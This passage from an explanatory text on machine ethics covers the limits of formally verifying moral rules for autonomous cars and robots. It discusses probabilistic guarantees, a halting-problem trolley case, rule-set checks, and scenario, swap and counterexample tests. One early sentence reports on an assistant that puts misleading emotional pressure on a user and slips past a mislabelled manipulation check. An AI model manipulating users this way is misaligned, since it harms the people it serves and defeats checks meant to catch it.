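*When Formal Systems Kill* (Abramson and Pike, 2011) explains how aircraft engineers state a similar limit. They prove that a system works as long as its faults stay within a certain number and are of certain kinds, then estimate the probability that this condition holds. The same method would work for the crash rule. Suppose the car classifies each of the five humans correctly with probability 0.98, and its errors are independent. The probability that all five labels are correct is 0.98⁵, or about 0.90, so the proof guarantees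 the intended choice with a probability of at least 0.90. The true figure may be higher, since some wrong labels don't affect the choice.

*Formal Raising* makes the same point about an assistant that puts misleading emotional pressure on a user. A reasoner that forbids manipulation will still allow the pressure if the program describing the conversation has labelled it harmless.

Physical machines can also differ from their models in ways unrelated to labels. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a robot arm for catching space debris. Researchers wrote 20 formal requirements for it, including where to grip and how to avoid collisions. Some of these looked satisfactory in simulation, but experiments with physical hardware exposed gaps. A crash rule that assumes a car can swerve within half a second also needs physical testing, on both worn and new tyres.

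### A trolley case no algorithm can decide

In the cases so far, a better camera or a clearer formula might have prevented the error. In *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics*, Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) construct a case in which a robot has all the relevant facts and one choice is clearly right, but no program can always find that choice.

An engineer with a criminal past delivers new software to control a railway switch. The software might send a trolley onto a track where people are working after some rare sequence of signals. A robot can read all the code. The robot must detain the engineer if any input would make the software do this, and eventually release her otherwise.

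The proof uses the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. No program can solve it in every case:

1. Suppose some program H always gives the right answer.
2. Write a program D that reads the text of any program and asks H whether that program stops when given its own text. If H answers yes, D runs forever. If H answers no, D stops.
3. Run D on its own text. If H predicts that D will stop, D runs forever, and if H predicts that D will run forever, D stops. H is wrong either way, so it can't exist.

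Englert and colleagues turn this into a question about the switch. For any program B and input y, they describe switch software that receives a signal of length n and runs B on y for n steps. If B stops in that time, the software sends the trolley towards the workers. Otherwise it sets the switch safely. Every run of the software is short, but a dangerous signal exists exactly when B eventually stops on y. A robot that could always judge such software correctly could solve the halting problem, which no program can do. So every robot will give a wrong answer, or never answer, for some switch software.

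Englert and colleagues rightly call the situation artificial. The theorem concerns the worst case among infinitely many possible programs, and they leave open how often a robot would fail on ordinary ones. A real switch controller also has limited memory and so a finite number of states. A model checker could in principle examine all of them, though there may be far too many in practice.

The robot could also refuse to approve any software without a proof of safety. Checking a finished proof is mechanical, even when finding one isn't. Englert and colleagues recommend a similar policy for real machines, with manufacturers required to supply a specification, the software and a proof that a computer can check. Under this policy, the robot would never release an engineer whose software was dangerous, provided the specification was right. It would detain some innocent engineers indefinitely, which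 the thought experiment counts as a moral failure, but a railway could just decline to buy software that came without a proof.

The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a car applying a rule to the crash case, where it only has to compare a few numbers for two options. It matters more for claims about every possible crash because, as Abramson and Pike note, no method can settle every question about what follows in first-order logic. If a prover runs all night without finding a proof, the claim may be false, or the prover may need more time. Englert and colleagues worry that a government could misuse their result by excusing a robot's war crime as a provably unavoidable exception. That excuse would fail unless the robot had faced an undecidable question, and even then someone would have chosen to deploy the robot.

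### Tests that expose mistakes

Dyoub and Lisi observe that most work on machine ethics is evaluated only informally or not at all. They propose checking rule sets for missing rules, contradictions, circular dependencies and redundancy. For example, if the camera reports `minor` but the crash rule uses `child`, such a check would find that nothing supplies facts about `child`. It would not find the fault in the smart home's rules, which have no gaps or contradictions.

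Scenario tests can find that kind of fault. The author describes a case, writes down the verdict she expects and then runs the rule. Dennis and Fisher tried to verify that their house would always evacuate in a fire, by day or night and whatever else was true. People who disagree about trolleys can still agree on this test. Writing down the verdict first matters because someone who sees the program's answer before forming her own may be inclined to approve it. It also improves on the TPTP loop of surprise and revision, since the author has a record of what she expected.

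*Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) used tests in this way for small programs. Seven master's students had to complete formal specifications, and each task came with test cases that would pass only if the specification was correct. With help from an AI tool, they succeeded in 85.7 per cent of their attempts. Moral rules are harder to test this way than a program that sorts a list, because people agree on the right answer only in some cases. Dennis and Fisher suggest that a system that learns its users' values over time could rerun standard scenarios after each change and report any verdict that conflicts with ordinary ethics.

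A swap test doesn't require an agreed verdict. The author changes one detail of a case and sees whether the choice changes, and then asks whether that detail should matter. Here are three of the rules from earlier sections:

| Change to the crash case | Fewest human deaths | Children first, then adults | Aircraft's ranking of broken principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Swerve | Straight | Straight |
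| Eve is an adult | Swerve | Swerve | Straight |
| No dogs in the car | Swerve | Straight | Tie |
| Ten more adult pedestrians | Swerve | Straight | Straight |

The second row confirms that age matters under the priority for children but not under the other two rules. In the last column, removing two dogs changes the result but adding ten pedestrians doesn't, which exposes the flaw described earlier in that ranking. The author can find this flaw without knowing whether the car ought to swerve in the original case. She should also try changes that make no moral difference, such as listing the options in a different order or describing one event as two. The description of the footbridge case fails this test, because treating the man's being hit and his death as separate events can make it permissible to push him.

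In a counterexample search, the author states a property that the rule should have, and a program looks for a crash that violates it. Suppose she has given children a weight of 4 to put them first, and wants to confirm that the option that kills fewer children always wins. If each option can kill up to five adults and one child, there are 12 possible death tolls per option and 144 possible pairs. In two of these pairs the rule wrongly selects the option that kills one child over the option that kills five adults, and in four more the options tie. Someone who tried twenty pairs at random would have about a 43 per cent chance of missing all six, but a computer can check all 144 almost instantly. A search limited to three adults per option would have found none of the six, so she needs to know how large a crash the search covered.

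A program can also produce examples without being given a property to check. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes STL Debugger, a tool that shows users examples of what a formula means. The researchers used it to formalize dangerous traffic situations and found it helpful even though they had backgrounds in logic. Siu and colleagues likewise recommend showing people example plans alongside a specification. They suggest asking people to pick the valid specification from several, rather than asking whether a single one is valid, because this may reduce the tendency to approve whatever they are shown. A resident who saw nothing wrong with a utility of −1 for electricity would probably object if the program showed her an example in which the house is on fire at night with the lights off and everyone still inside.
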